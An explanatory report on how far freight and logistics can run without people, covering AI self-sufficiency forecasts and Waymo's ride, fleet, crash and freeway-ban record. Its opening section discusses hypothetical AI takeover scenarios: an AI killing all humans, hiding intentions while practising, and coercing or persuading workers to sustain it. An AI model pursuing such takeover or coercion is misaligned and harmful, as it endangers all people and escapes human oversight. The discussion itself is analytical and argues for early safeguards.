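# Driverless vehicles and automated warehouses: how far freight and logistics can run without people

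## What driverless operation is, and why AI forecasters watch logistics

Driverless operation means that a vehicle moves with nobody on board to drive, supervise or take over. Robotaxis run this way in several American and Chinese cities, as do haul trucks in some open-pit mines, vehicles in some container ports and some delivery drones. In warehouses, robots bring goods to workers who used to walk to the shelves. People still do a lot of physical work around all these machines. Much of it is handling, which covers loading, unloading, picking, packing, coupling, lashing and fuelling.

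One way to judge how far freight and logistics could run without people is to ask what would still move if everyone stopped driving and handling goods tomorrow. Freight companies care about a mild version of this question because drivers and handlers cost money. Some AI forecasters care about the extreme version because people still move and handle most of the chips, fuel and spare parts that AI systems depend on.

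### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, proposed a milestone that she finds more useful than the vague term "artificial general intelligence". The milestone is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support it, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

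The machines would first have to keep themselves running by repairing and eventually replacing their power supply, buildings and chips. Then they would have to grow. Cotra imagines robots that mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres and power stations. Every item on her list involves moving something from one place to another, though she does not list trucks or ships. In January 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

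She tracks this milestone because it bears on human extinction. An AI that killed everyone before it could sustain itself would also end itself, since nobody would be left to keep the power on.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes the same argument in more detail in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). The post responds to a scenario by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in which everyone on Earth falls dead in the same second. It argues that the system that keeps the AI running would then fail too. AI systems need electricity from a grid, and people run the grid's power plants. Countless parts of the grid can break, and people make and install many of the replacements. AI Impacts estimates that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, last about five to seven years. Making new ones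 takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few firms at each step and the steps scattered around the world. Engineers carry much of the know-how in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship.

Based on the GPU figure, operators would have to replace roughly a seventh to a fifth of such chips every year to keep their stock steady, and the replacements would have to be delivered.

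AI Impacts responds to four objections. First, a very capable AI might work out how to run the whole supply chain by itself. AI Impacts replies that perhaps it could, but it could not be confident of this without trying. Good robot hands would not be enough to settle the matter, because most humans have good hands and still find particular skills hard to learn. Second, the AI could practise first, but people would notice it making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice a hidden intention. Third, the AI might enslave or persuade the workers it needs, but it would have to win over all of them, across many countries, which is harder than winning over a chosen few. Fourth, the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to kill everyone, though it grants that murder-suicide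 happens among humans and deserves some thought here.

Several commenters on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* disagreed with its argument. One objected that an AI able to kill everybody in an instant would, by assumption, already have secured its independence, and would hardly make such an obvious mistake. Another expected that a greedy AI would use the fewest resources by keeping some humans around, possibly for generations. A third worried about an AI just competent enough to cause a catastrophe but not to realise, until too late, that it needed maintenance crews. This last case is the hardest for the argument, because needing people restrains an AI only if it knows that it needs them.

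Ordinary commercial automation also weakens two of the replies. Companies that automate mines, ports and chip factories for profit openly carry out the same tests that AI Impacts expects people to notice. And the fewer workers the supply chain needs, the fewer an AI would have to coerce or persuade.

Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take and keep control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks. They could also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lack. So she argues against waiting until an AI population is self-sufficient to put safeguards in place.

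### How many people AI needs

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate that Asterisk magazine published in June 2026, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by about forty years on when AI might become self-sufficient. Lee is a journalist at Understanding AI who has written about self-driving cars and sidewalk robots. Cotra repeated her forecast of better-than-even odds within ten years. Lee put the chance within twenty years below 10 percent, gave fifty years as his median, and allowed a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

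Lee's main argument is that firms will automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot, repairing it, or unloading a self-driving truck. He expects this because he thinks specialised machines, such as an arm bolted to a factory floor or a self-driving car, will stay cheaper and easier to repair than humanoid robots. Firms will then expand by adding both machines and people. The remaining tasks are also spread across many places. If a mine in Chile supplies some material, somebody has to be at that mine.

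Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining work. She suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, and the AI is improving fast. Lee also doubts the hardware, especially the hands, the durability and the cost of repair. He asked what would happen if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answered that by then companies will have trained AI systems on much of the workers' unwritten knowledge, because it is profitable, and that smarter systems will learn the rest by trial and error.

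Freight today fits Lee's account fairly well. A driverless truck replaces the driver on a long stretch of highway, but a person still works at the loading dock. His argument also shows why percentages can mislead. If the labour in each delivery falls by 99 percent and the number of deliveries grows a hundredfold, the number of workers stays the same.

Cotra most wants to know that number. She guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the existing AI population, and Lee did not dispute this, but neither estimated how many of those people work in transport. She would like someone to map the whole production chain, work out how many humans could die today without affecting the AIs, and track the figure over time. This matters for her threat models because once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could keep a hostile system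 going.

They also discussed a halfway point, in which an AI makes all the decisions and directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. Cotra asked whether thousands of people might then be enough. Lee first guessed it would take tens of millions, but later said he did not know whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

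### One server, from chip factory to data centre

AI hardware has become a large part of air freight. Taiwan's exports rose 44.2 percent in the first eight months of 2026, to $574.3 billion. Data-processing machines made up 33.5 percent of that total, according to Chatterjee (2026) in *Is Taiwan’s AI engine on fire?*. Taiwan's EVA Airways gets up to half of its cargo revenue from AI-related shipments, according to The Standard's *AI race redraws Asian air cargo, replacing e-commerce as growth engine* (2026). John (2026), in *Asia to North America*, calls the route between the two continents air cargo's hottest lane.

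A server's main chip may start out on a silicon wafer in Arizona, at a plant owned by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Workers pack the wafers, a truck takes them to an airport, and a cargo plane flies them to Taiwan, where a second truck takes them to a packaging plant. Packaging joins the chip to its memory and to the base that connects it to a circuit board. TSMC was sending wafers this way because Arizona lacked the packaging services that customers such as Nvidia require, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Arizona Chips Are Reportedly Being Flown Back to Taiwan for Packaging*, which relays a Taiwanese newspaper. The memory may come from South Korea on another plane, with more trucks at either end.

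A third truck carries the finished chips to a warehouse near Taoyuan airport, outside Taipei. Omni Logistics runs one such warehouse, which takes in standard trucks, flatbeds and heavy transport. The server's boards and metal case come from a different factory. *Supply Chain Topology*, the server maker Wiwynn's map of its own routes, shows these parts being made in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. Ground crews at the airport secure the cargo on pallets, tow it across the apron and lift it into a second freighter, which pilots fly to North America.

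Wiwynn assembles its servers and tests them in racks, the tall cabinets that hold them, at hubs in Mexico, Czechia and Johor Bahru. So a fourth truck takes the parts from the arrival airport to the Mexican plant, where workers unpack them and assemble and test the rack. A fifth truck carries the rack to the data centre.

Other racks are flown across the ocean fully assembled. They are too bulky for the holds of passenger aircraft and need dedicated freighters, according to *Boom AI zaplnil nákladní letadla. Místo levných balíčků vozí servery a čipy*, iDNES.cz's Czech summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The freight forwarder Flexport (2026) sometimes charters a Boeing 747 for oversized pieces, and its ground crews collect cargo straight from the tarmac to avoid waiting in the airport's handling terminals.

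The last few metres are awkward. Flexport says a single rack can weigh up to 3,500 to 4,000 pounds (1.6 to 1.8 tonnes). An ordinary truck's lift-gate often fails under that load, so the truck's floor has to be level with the loading dock. A minor bump in the road can unseat the GPUs. The backup power systems often contain lithium-ion batteries, which fall under dangerous-goods rules. FedEx's *Inside The AI Data Center Supply Chain* recommends specialist teams to move the equipment from the aircraft to the truck and into the data hall. These companies sell careful handling, so they have reason to stress how hard it is, but the prices make their caution believable. PortCalls' *Dimerco lists six supply chain pressures shaping AI logistics* puts a fully fitted rack at close to $4 million and describes one project that moved 320 racks.

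The chip from Arizona makes seven trips, five by truck and two by air, not counting short trips around airports. People load and unload it each time. Driverless trucks could do the driving on the five truck trips, but they would not eliminate any of the loading or unloading.

### Levels of automation and grades of human involvement

The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers. It has six levels:

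- **Level 0:** a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- **Level 1:** the system either steers or controls the speed, and the driver does the rest.
- **Level 2:** the system does both, while the driver watches the road and supervises.
- **Level 3:** the system does the whole driving task within set limits, but a person must be ready to take over on request.
- **Level 4:** the system also copes with its own failures, still within set limits, and needs nobody to step in.
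- **Level 5:** the system can drive wherever and whenever a human driver could.

From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software together are called an automated driving system. The roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours it is designed for are its operational design domain. When a Level 4 system cannot continue, it brings the vehicle to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition, which may be on the shoulder or in the lane. Current robotaxis are Level 4.

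This scale only partly answers the question of what would move without people. It covers public roads, so it excludes trains, aircraft and the closed parts of mines and ports. It also describes only how driving is divided between people and machines, and leaves out all other work. An empty driver's seat does not show a vehicle's level, because someone can remotely steer a vehicle that has no automation. The 2021 edition also allows a Level 3 vehicle to have nobody inside if someone elsewhere is ready to take over.

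SAE International distinguishes two kinds of remote help that people often confuse. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle, and the standard does not count this as automation. In remote assistance, the person only gives information or advice. For example, a car might stop in front of a large object in its lane. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed, but the car still does the driving. An interviewer in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) thought both ideas were a little ahead of the industry at the time. Remote assistance is now routine in robotaxi fleets.

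A scale for independence has to follow the people instead of the software:

| Grade | Where the person is | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | At the controls | Watches the road, ready to take over |
| Observer | On board | Rides along with no duty to drive |
| Remote driving | At a distance | Steers, brakes or accelerates directly |
| Remote assistance | At a distance | Gives information or advice while the vehicle drives |
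| Ground support only | At the depot or roadside | Charges, cleans, repairs, inspects, recovers and dispatches vehicles |
| Nobody | Nowhere | Nothing, because machines do the support work as well |

A remotely driven van counts as driverless because nobody is on board, even though a person drives it the whole way. When a company announces a driverless service, it is therefore worth asking which grade it means. Most fleets also combine several grades, with remote assistants in an office and ground staff at the depot. Even a Level 5 car would still need a person for maintenance such as changing tyres. SAE's list of fleet operations includes repairs, along with checking that vehicles are ready, dispatching them, and dealing with the police and emergency services.

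### Deployment, capability and independence

Companies and regulators mostly publish counts of vehicles, trips or miles, which measure deployment, or how much the machines do in ordinary service. Deployment can differ greatly from capability, which is what the machines could do if their owners used them everywhere they would work. Both can differ greatly from independence, which is how much the machines would keep doing if the people around them left.

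Deployment can lag well behind capability. Lee's example is Starship, whose sidewalk robots he watched delivering lunches at George Mason University six years before the debate. The robots, boxes on wheels that drove at four miles an hour, worked, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown considerably, but its robots have not become ubiquitous. Lee did not think the hardware lacked a breakthrough. He suspected that the obstacles were the cost of making the robots reliable, the labour of maintaining them and the thin margins on a delivered lunch. Similarly, he thought the robotaxi company Waymo had working technology but still needed years to build vehicles and win regulators' approval. Denain and Rivière (2026) describe a more basic limit in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*: even if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work,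 somebody would have to build them.

Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry and its supply chain by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist, because companies in the industry like new technology and face few consumer rules. Her argument is more convincing for chip factories than for trucks, because freight uses public roads and shared airspace, where the law can keep capable machines out of service for a long time.

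Counts of driverless cars in service overstate how independently the cars run, because most of the human support is out of sight. The counts leave out the remote assistants, the people who plug the cars in and the crews that retrieve cars that have stopped.

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests a stricter measure, asking how far a sector's output would fall if all the humans were removed. She writes that in every major sector, the answer has always been 100 percent. Modern farm yields would collapse without tractors and combine harvesters, but with no people to work them, the machines would sit idle and everyone would starve just as surely as in the year 1000.

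She uses "adequacy" for the first point at which output would stay above zero without people. Parity comes when removing the machines would hurt output more than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would raise it. These thresholds measure output, so adding driverless trucks makes no difference if they all sit empty at the dock. Freight would reach adequacy once some goods could keep moving from mine to factory to data centre, however slowly, with nobody working at the docks, in the depots or remotely.

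## Waymo's paid rides and fleet size

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the top provider of paid driverless rides in the United States, according to a Bloomberg interview that Claims Journal republished in February 2026. Its cars carry people instead of goods, but Waymo has published a longer record of figures than any other operator of a driverless fleet on American roads, so its record is useful for learning what such figures measure.

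### Weekly paid rides

Waymo's best-known figure, its number of paid rides per week, rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. It passed 250,000 in April 2025, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting site whose pages appear to be machine-written. It passed 400,000 in February 2026, when Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* announced a $16 billion investment.

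| Date | Paid rides per week | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | |
| December 2025 | | 3,067 |
| February 2026 | over 400,000 | |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | |
| April 2026 | | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | "over half a million" | 4,488 |

Waymo's official figure for weekly trips has barely moved since March. FutureSearch notes that Alphabet gave no weekly number on its July and October earnings calls. On 17 November a Waymo spokesperson still cited "over half a million trips each week". Waymo releases the number when it chooses, in a blog post, an interview or a post on X, and nearly always rounds it. A long gap between updates could therefore mean that growth has stalled, or only that the company is waiting to reach the next round number.

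Either way, Waymo is far from its target of one million rides a week by the end of 2026. In December 2025, Waymo's *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025) described the company as on a path to that number. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, repeated the target in the February interview, and the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) still reported it in May. To reach it, rides would have had to double between March and December. FutureSearch calls this highly improbable and puts the November figure at between 550,000 and 700,000 rides a week.

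### Vehicles and markets

Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes, so the best totals come from its recalls. When Waymo finds a software fault, it files a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, and reports how many vehicles are affected. Because Waymo owns its cars and they run much the same software, a recall can cover roughly the whole fleet. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* gives 3,791 vehicles, built up to 20 April 2026. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* gives 3,871 for June, and FutureSearch gives 4,488 for November, which Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) rounds to 4,500.

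The figure of 3,067 is a little less certain. The Machine Herald (2026), whose articles are written by an AI model, attributes it to TechCrunch and says it refers to cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. Oh puts the fleet at "more than 3,000" in December 2025, which is consistent with that figure.

Recall counts are available only when something goes wrong, and they include all affected cars, even idle ones. A Bloomberg breakdown from 1 September, relayed in *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026), gives a rough idea of where the cars operate: more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens each in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Herger puts the total at 3,800 or more.

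Reports also differ on the number of markets. In early December, UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch, reported 15. Two weeks earlier, Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported 13 operating areas. Part of the gap may come from how people divide metropolitan areas. Herger's list, for example, has 14 rows, and he gets to 15 by counting San José separately from San Francisco.

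Dividing rides by vehicles gives a rough measure of how hard each car works:

500,000 rides ÷ 3,067 vehicles ÷ 7 days ≈ 23 rides per vehicle per day

The two inputs are three months apart, though, and the fleet was growing. With the April fleet of 3,791, the answer falls to about 19, so the real figure for March probably lies between 19 and the earlier answer. With the November fleet and the same half a million rides, it would be 16. That is a minimum, because "over half a million" could mean 650,000, which would raise the answer to about 21.

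Waymo's review of 2025 reports over 14 million trips and 3.8 million rider hours, or about 16 minutes per trip if the hours count each trip once regardless of how many people were in the car. At 23 rides a day, a car would then carry passengers for a little over six hours out of 24 and spend the rest driving to pickups, charging, waiting or parked.

### California's quarterly data

Regulatory filings in California provide a check on Waymo's own numbers. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services in the state, requires robotaxi companies to report within about a month of the end of each quarter. The CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page lists Waymo as the only company filing under its deployment programme. Others, including Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, file under a pilot programme. Waymo claims confidentiality for parts of its reports, and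 the CPUC redacts those parts while it reviews the claims.

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the filing for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September, its busiest month there, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50 percent more than in September 2025 but only 8 percent above the best weekly rate of the spring. Rides had averaged around 288,000 a week in July and August, during and just after a pause in freeway driving. The quarter's total was 4.08 million.

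These figures suggest that Waymo is still growing, but much more slowly than when it went from 400,000 to 500,000 weekly rides in seven weeks. California had roughly 2,100 of the 3,800 cars in the September breakdown, so if cars elsewhere were as busy, Waymo was giving about 645,000 rides a week nationwide. The true number is likely lower, because cars in cities Waymo entered recently probably have fewer customers.

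Herger estimates a much higher total of about 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week, by scaling up from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. But in Hubbard's data, California as a whole had under 1.3 million rides a month in July and August, so Herger seems to have mistaken a statewide figure for a Bay Area one.

The miles moved in the opposite direction from the rides. Between the second and third quarters, Waymo's California mileage rose 18 percent to 33.3 million while rides fell 3 percent. Hubbard also reports that the share of miles with no rider on board went from 41.1 to 47.9 percent. Working backwards from those percentages gives the following:

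| California | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.21 million | 4.08 million |
| Total miles | 28.2 million | 33.3 million |
| Miles with a rider | 16.6 million | 17.3 million |
| Miles without a rider | 11.6 million | 16.0 million |
| Total miles per ride | 6.7 | 8.2 |

Of the roughly 5.1 million extra miles, about 4.4 million were driven empty. The rest came from longer trips, as the average ride grew from 3.93 to 4.25 miles, which more than offset the drop in the number of rides. Total mileage rose 18 percent, but mileage with passengers rose only about 4 percent.

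Hubbard offers several possible reasons for the empty driving, though the data are not enough to determine which is correct. Waymo may have added cars faster than customers over a slow summer. It may have been preparing new territory, since its filing now covers 18 counties instead of five. Or the partial return to freeways may have left cars badly placed.

Some empty driving is unavoidable, because the next passenger is rarely where the last one got out. *Only 54% of miles traveled by Waymos in California have a passenger* measures the share over roughly the first thousand days of commercial service. In an earlier analysis that Hubbard cites, the share rose from 45 to about 58 percent as the service matured. It then fell by about half of that gain in the third quarter. Empty miles also require some human labour, because remote-assistance stops increase with miles driven, not rides sold.

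### Rides, miles, vehicles and hours

A paid ride counts as one sale whether the passenger goes one mile or twenty, so a company can raise its ride count by serving short trips in a dense city centre. Fleet size measures capacity, or how much service the company could provide if every car were busy. The hours that cars spend carrying paying passengers would show how much of that capacity is earning money, but Waymo has published them only as a yearly total.

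Mileage reflects the cars' wear, energy use and exposure to crashes, and Waymo updates it more regularly than its ride figures. Its cars had driven 96 million miles without a human driver by June 2025, according to EVMagz, and about 171 million by the end of that year, according to Oh. Waymo's figures for individual cities add up to 221 million miles by March 2026, and the next update gave 271.3 million by June. FutureSearch puts the pace in late November at 6 million miles a week, up by about half from 3.9 million in the second quarter. The official ride figure did not change over that period.

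For freight, the most useful of these measures is miles with a load, because a haulier earns money by moving a load and loses money bringing an empty truck back. The nearest robotaxi equivalent is miles with a rider, about 17.3 million in California in the third quarter. Total mileage was almost twice that, so using it would overstate the useful work.

Ride counts are the least useful measure for freight, partly because passengers walk to the car, load their own bags and get out at the other end. A pallet has to be loaded and unloaded by a person or a machine.

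### The crash record

On its safety page, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles in five areas through June 2026, 82 percent below the human benchmark of 3.77. Crashes in which an airbag went off were also 82 percent less frequent than the human benchmark, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95 percent less frequent. The reduction was largest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. It was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against 169, perhaps because a car can do little about someone hitting it from behind.

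The comparison works in several steps:

- Waymo takes its own crashes from reports that federal rules require, and counts them regardless of fault. For serious injuries, it looks for the police report.
- For humans, it takes passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in the same counties and divides by the miles such vehicles drove there. It leaves out freeways.
- It raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police.
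- It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes.

Without the third step, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have about 74 percent fewer. The 95 percent figure is more fragile because it depends on about three Waymo crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 58. Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time. Three additional serious crashes would still leave a reduction of about 90 percent.

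Hawkins, transportation editor at The Verge, reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's safety data incomplete. The most important gap for freight is freeways, where long-distance trucks spend most of their time. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. It also has too few miles to report deaths separately, and its cities get little or no snow.

Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars, whereas a taxi or trucking company would want to compare the system with a sober professional in a modern vehicle. Waymo replies that nobody publishes the crash and mileage data this would require, but it cites an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which covers 25 million miles and is still under peer review. That study found 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90 percent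 fewer than for people driving recent models, a group that still includes drunk drivers.

A subtler problem is that nearly half of Waymo's recent California miles had no rider to injure, while every human-driven car contains at least one person. Waymo answers that it also counts injuries to pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags go off whether or not the seats are occupied. The airbag argument is fairly convincing because the reduction in airbag deployments is just as large.

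Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles after some had passed stopped school buses, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. The same month, California barred the company from freeways because its cars kept entering construction zones, and Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, contrasts the state's phrase "imminent hazard" with Waymo's crash statistics. The state and Waymo can both be right, because a fleet can crash far less than people do overall and still repeat a mistake that almost no human driver would make.

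Hubbard reports that the CPUC counted 201 Waymo collisions in California in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second. The third-quarter rate of 6.0 per million miles is about nine times the injury rate on Waymo's page because the CPUC counts any contact, however minor.

### Tesla and Zoox

By one count, Tesla now has more robotaxis than Waymo in Texas. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) reports that the state's public register listed 1,302 Tesla vehicles and 1,297 Waymo vehicles on 11 November. Tesla's total, up from 739 a month earlier, consisted of 729 Model Y cars and 573 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals.

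The register lists vehicles that a company may run without a driver in Texas. It does not show whether they are in service, how many rides they give or whether a safety employee is on board. In the September breakdown, Waymo had about 500 cars across Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, well under half the number on the register ten weeks later. Waymo may have added many cars in that time, but some of the registered cars were probably not yet carrying passengers.

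Tesla's rides in California do not count as driverless. The company holds the same kind of permit as a limousine firm, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, and a CPUC official said in March that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" there. Under that permit, Tesla does not have to file the quarterly reports that Waymo must file.

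Zoox builds its own vehicle, which has no driver's seat. Its San Francisco rides were still free in August 2026, when it started charging passengers in Las Vegas. A federal exemption granted in July allows it to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, but that limit is little guide to the size of its current fleet. Platform Aeronaut tried to count Zoox's vehicles from its public California filings, but found that they contain no vehicle identifiers.

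| Service | Vehicles | Who is on board to drive or supervise | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all US markets | 4,488 in recall | Nobody | Yes |
| Tesla, Texas | 1,302 registered | Register does not show | Register does not show |
| Tesla, California | No driverless fleet | A human driver | Yes, under a limousine-type permit |
| Zoox, San Francisco | No public count | Nobody | No |
| Zoox, Las Vegas | No public count | Nobody | Yes, since August 2026 |

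Only Waymo has a published fleet count, a published ride count and paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Until Tesla or Zoox reports how many paid driverless rides it provides, its vehicle count cannot show how close it is to catching up.

### Waymo's share of ride-hailing

Waymo's service is still small next to ordinary ride-hailing. Uber handled over 13 billion trips in 2025, according to The Machine Herald, while Waymo gave 15 million rides, or a little over 0.1 percent as many. At 500,000 a week, Waymo would give 26 million a year, or 0.2 percent of Uber's total. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because Uber's figure covers the whole world and includes food deliveries. The two totals also overlap slightly, because passengers in Austin and Atlanta book Waymo's cars through Uber's app.

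Waymo's share of ride-hailing trips in the United States alone must therefore be larger than 0.2 percent, though it is probably still in the low single digits. JPMorgan analysts quoted by Oh expect it to reach 7 percent by 2030 and think this could prove conservative. If that forecast is right, Uber, Lyft and rival robotaxi companies would still provide the other 93 percent of trips.

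## Waymo's freeway ban and the limits of where driverless cars can go

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides where driverless cars may drive in the state, barred Waymo from every freeway there. The same day, Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other markets. Its cars still drive themselves on city streets.

### From opening to ban

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, after testing there since at least August 2024, according to UA.News' *California bans Waymo from freeway trips*. By the following autumn, it offered freeway rides in five of the 13 operating areas that Aguilar Prieto counted: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

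In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that his car sped up as it passed construction signs and flashing lights. Police chased it until it left the highway.

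Waymo halted freeway driving on 19 May and updated all the affected cars in the second half of June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. It resumed freeway rides for passengers at the end of July, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

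Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes. The company recorded eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway-patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. In a video described by Potter (2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down. Waymo tightened its limits on freeway driving that day, according to a Vietnamese newspaper's account of the recall filings (Tiền Phong, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*), but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November.

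The DMV imposed its ban two days later and announced it on 17 November. It called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, even after an earlier restriction and a round of fixes. Waymo replied that the Route 101 encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Waymo's first point is fair, but the second is hard to accept because its own filings list 13 such entries in the spring and 11 in the autumn. It is unclear whether human drivers enter such zones more or less often per freeway mile.

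On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of all 4,488 cars over the closed lanes. Its interim remedy is to keep them off freeways, and as of 30 November it had no final remedy. The DMV will review the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Neither side has given a date. Waymo is still testing on freeways with safety drivers, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* suggests it may do so outside California.

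### What an operational design domain contains

It is easy to picture an operational design domain as a shape on a map, but area is only one of its conditions. Waymo's troubles in 2026 involved several others:

| Condition | Example from Waymo |
|---|---|
| Road type | Freeways, open to riders in five markets until November |
| Speed | Flooded roads with limits of about 40 mph or more |
| Area | 50 square miles of Denver |
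| Weather | Rain and fog inside the domain, high flood risk outside it |
| Road works | Closed lanes, closed ramps, wet asphalt |
| Emergency scenes | Police slowing traffic or directing it by hand |
| Working infrastructure | Traffic lights during a power cut |

Light belongs on the list too, because a company can exclude night driving, though none of Waymo's recalls described here blames darkness.

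A company can exclude a neighbourhood or a type of road in advance, but road works and police scenes are harder to exclude because they appear on roads that were inside the domain an hour earlier. The car has to detect the change, and a Level 4 system that cannot continue should then stop safely. When conditions changed on the freeways, Waymo's cars sometimes kept going at speed.

In May, a Waymo reached a junction where a police officer was directing traffic, recognised the signal to stop, and stopped. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the space ahead cleared, the car drove off without permission and hit another vehicle. The software did not reliably keep obeying a hand signal once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November and filed a second recall on the same day as the freeway one, according to The Straits Times.

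Waymo has also had to take its cars off ordinary streets, during a blackout in San Francisco, because they could not cope without working traffic lights, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

California's updated rules now let local officials use geofencing, or electronic boundaries, to limit access to an area during an emergency, and require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Geofencing helps only if someone sets the boundary in time.

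### What the system can do, what Waymo offers and what the law allows

Colorado law allows Waymo to do far more in Denver than it does now. The state prevents cities from regulating driverless cars, and its utilities commission licensed Waymo's vehicles as "luxury limousines" because it had no application form for autonomous ones. Waymo certified its own technology as safe by ticking a box. It runs only 60 cars in Denver, over 50 square miles, according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. Waymo also needs property owners' permission to use private roads, and Denver's airport has let it map its roads but not carry passengers on them.

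Waymo needs approval from both the California DMV and the CPUC to serve new areas of the state. In November 2025, the DMV opened the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California to Waymo's cars, as CBS News reported in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo applied to the CPUC in January 2026, in *Advice Letter 0004*, and the commission approved an expansion in mid-August. The area in Waymo's quarterly filing then grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298. Hubbard calls this "a statement of intent", since the public data do not show where in that area people took rides.

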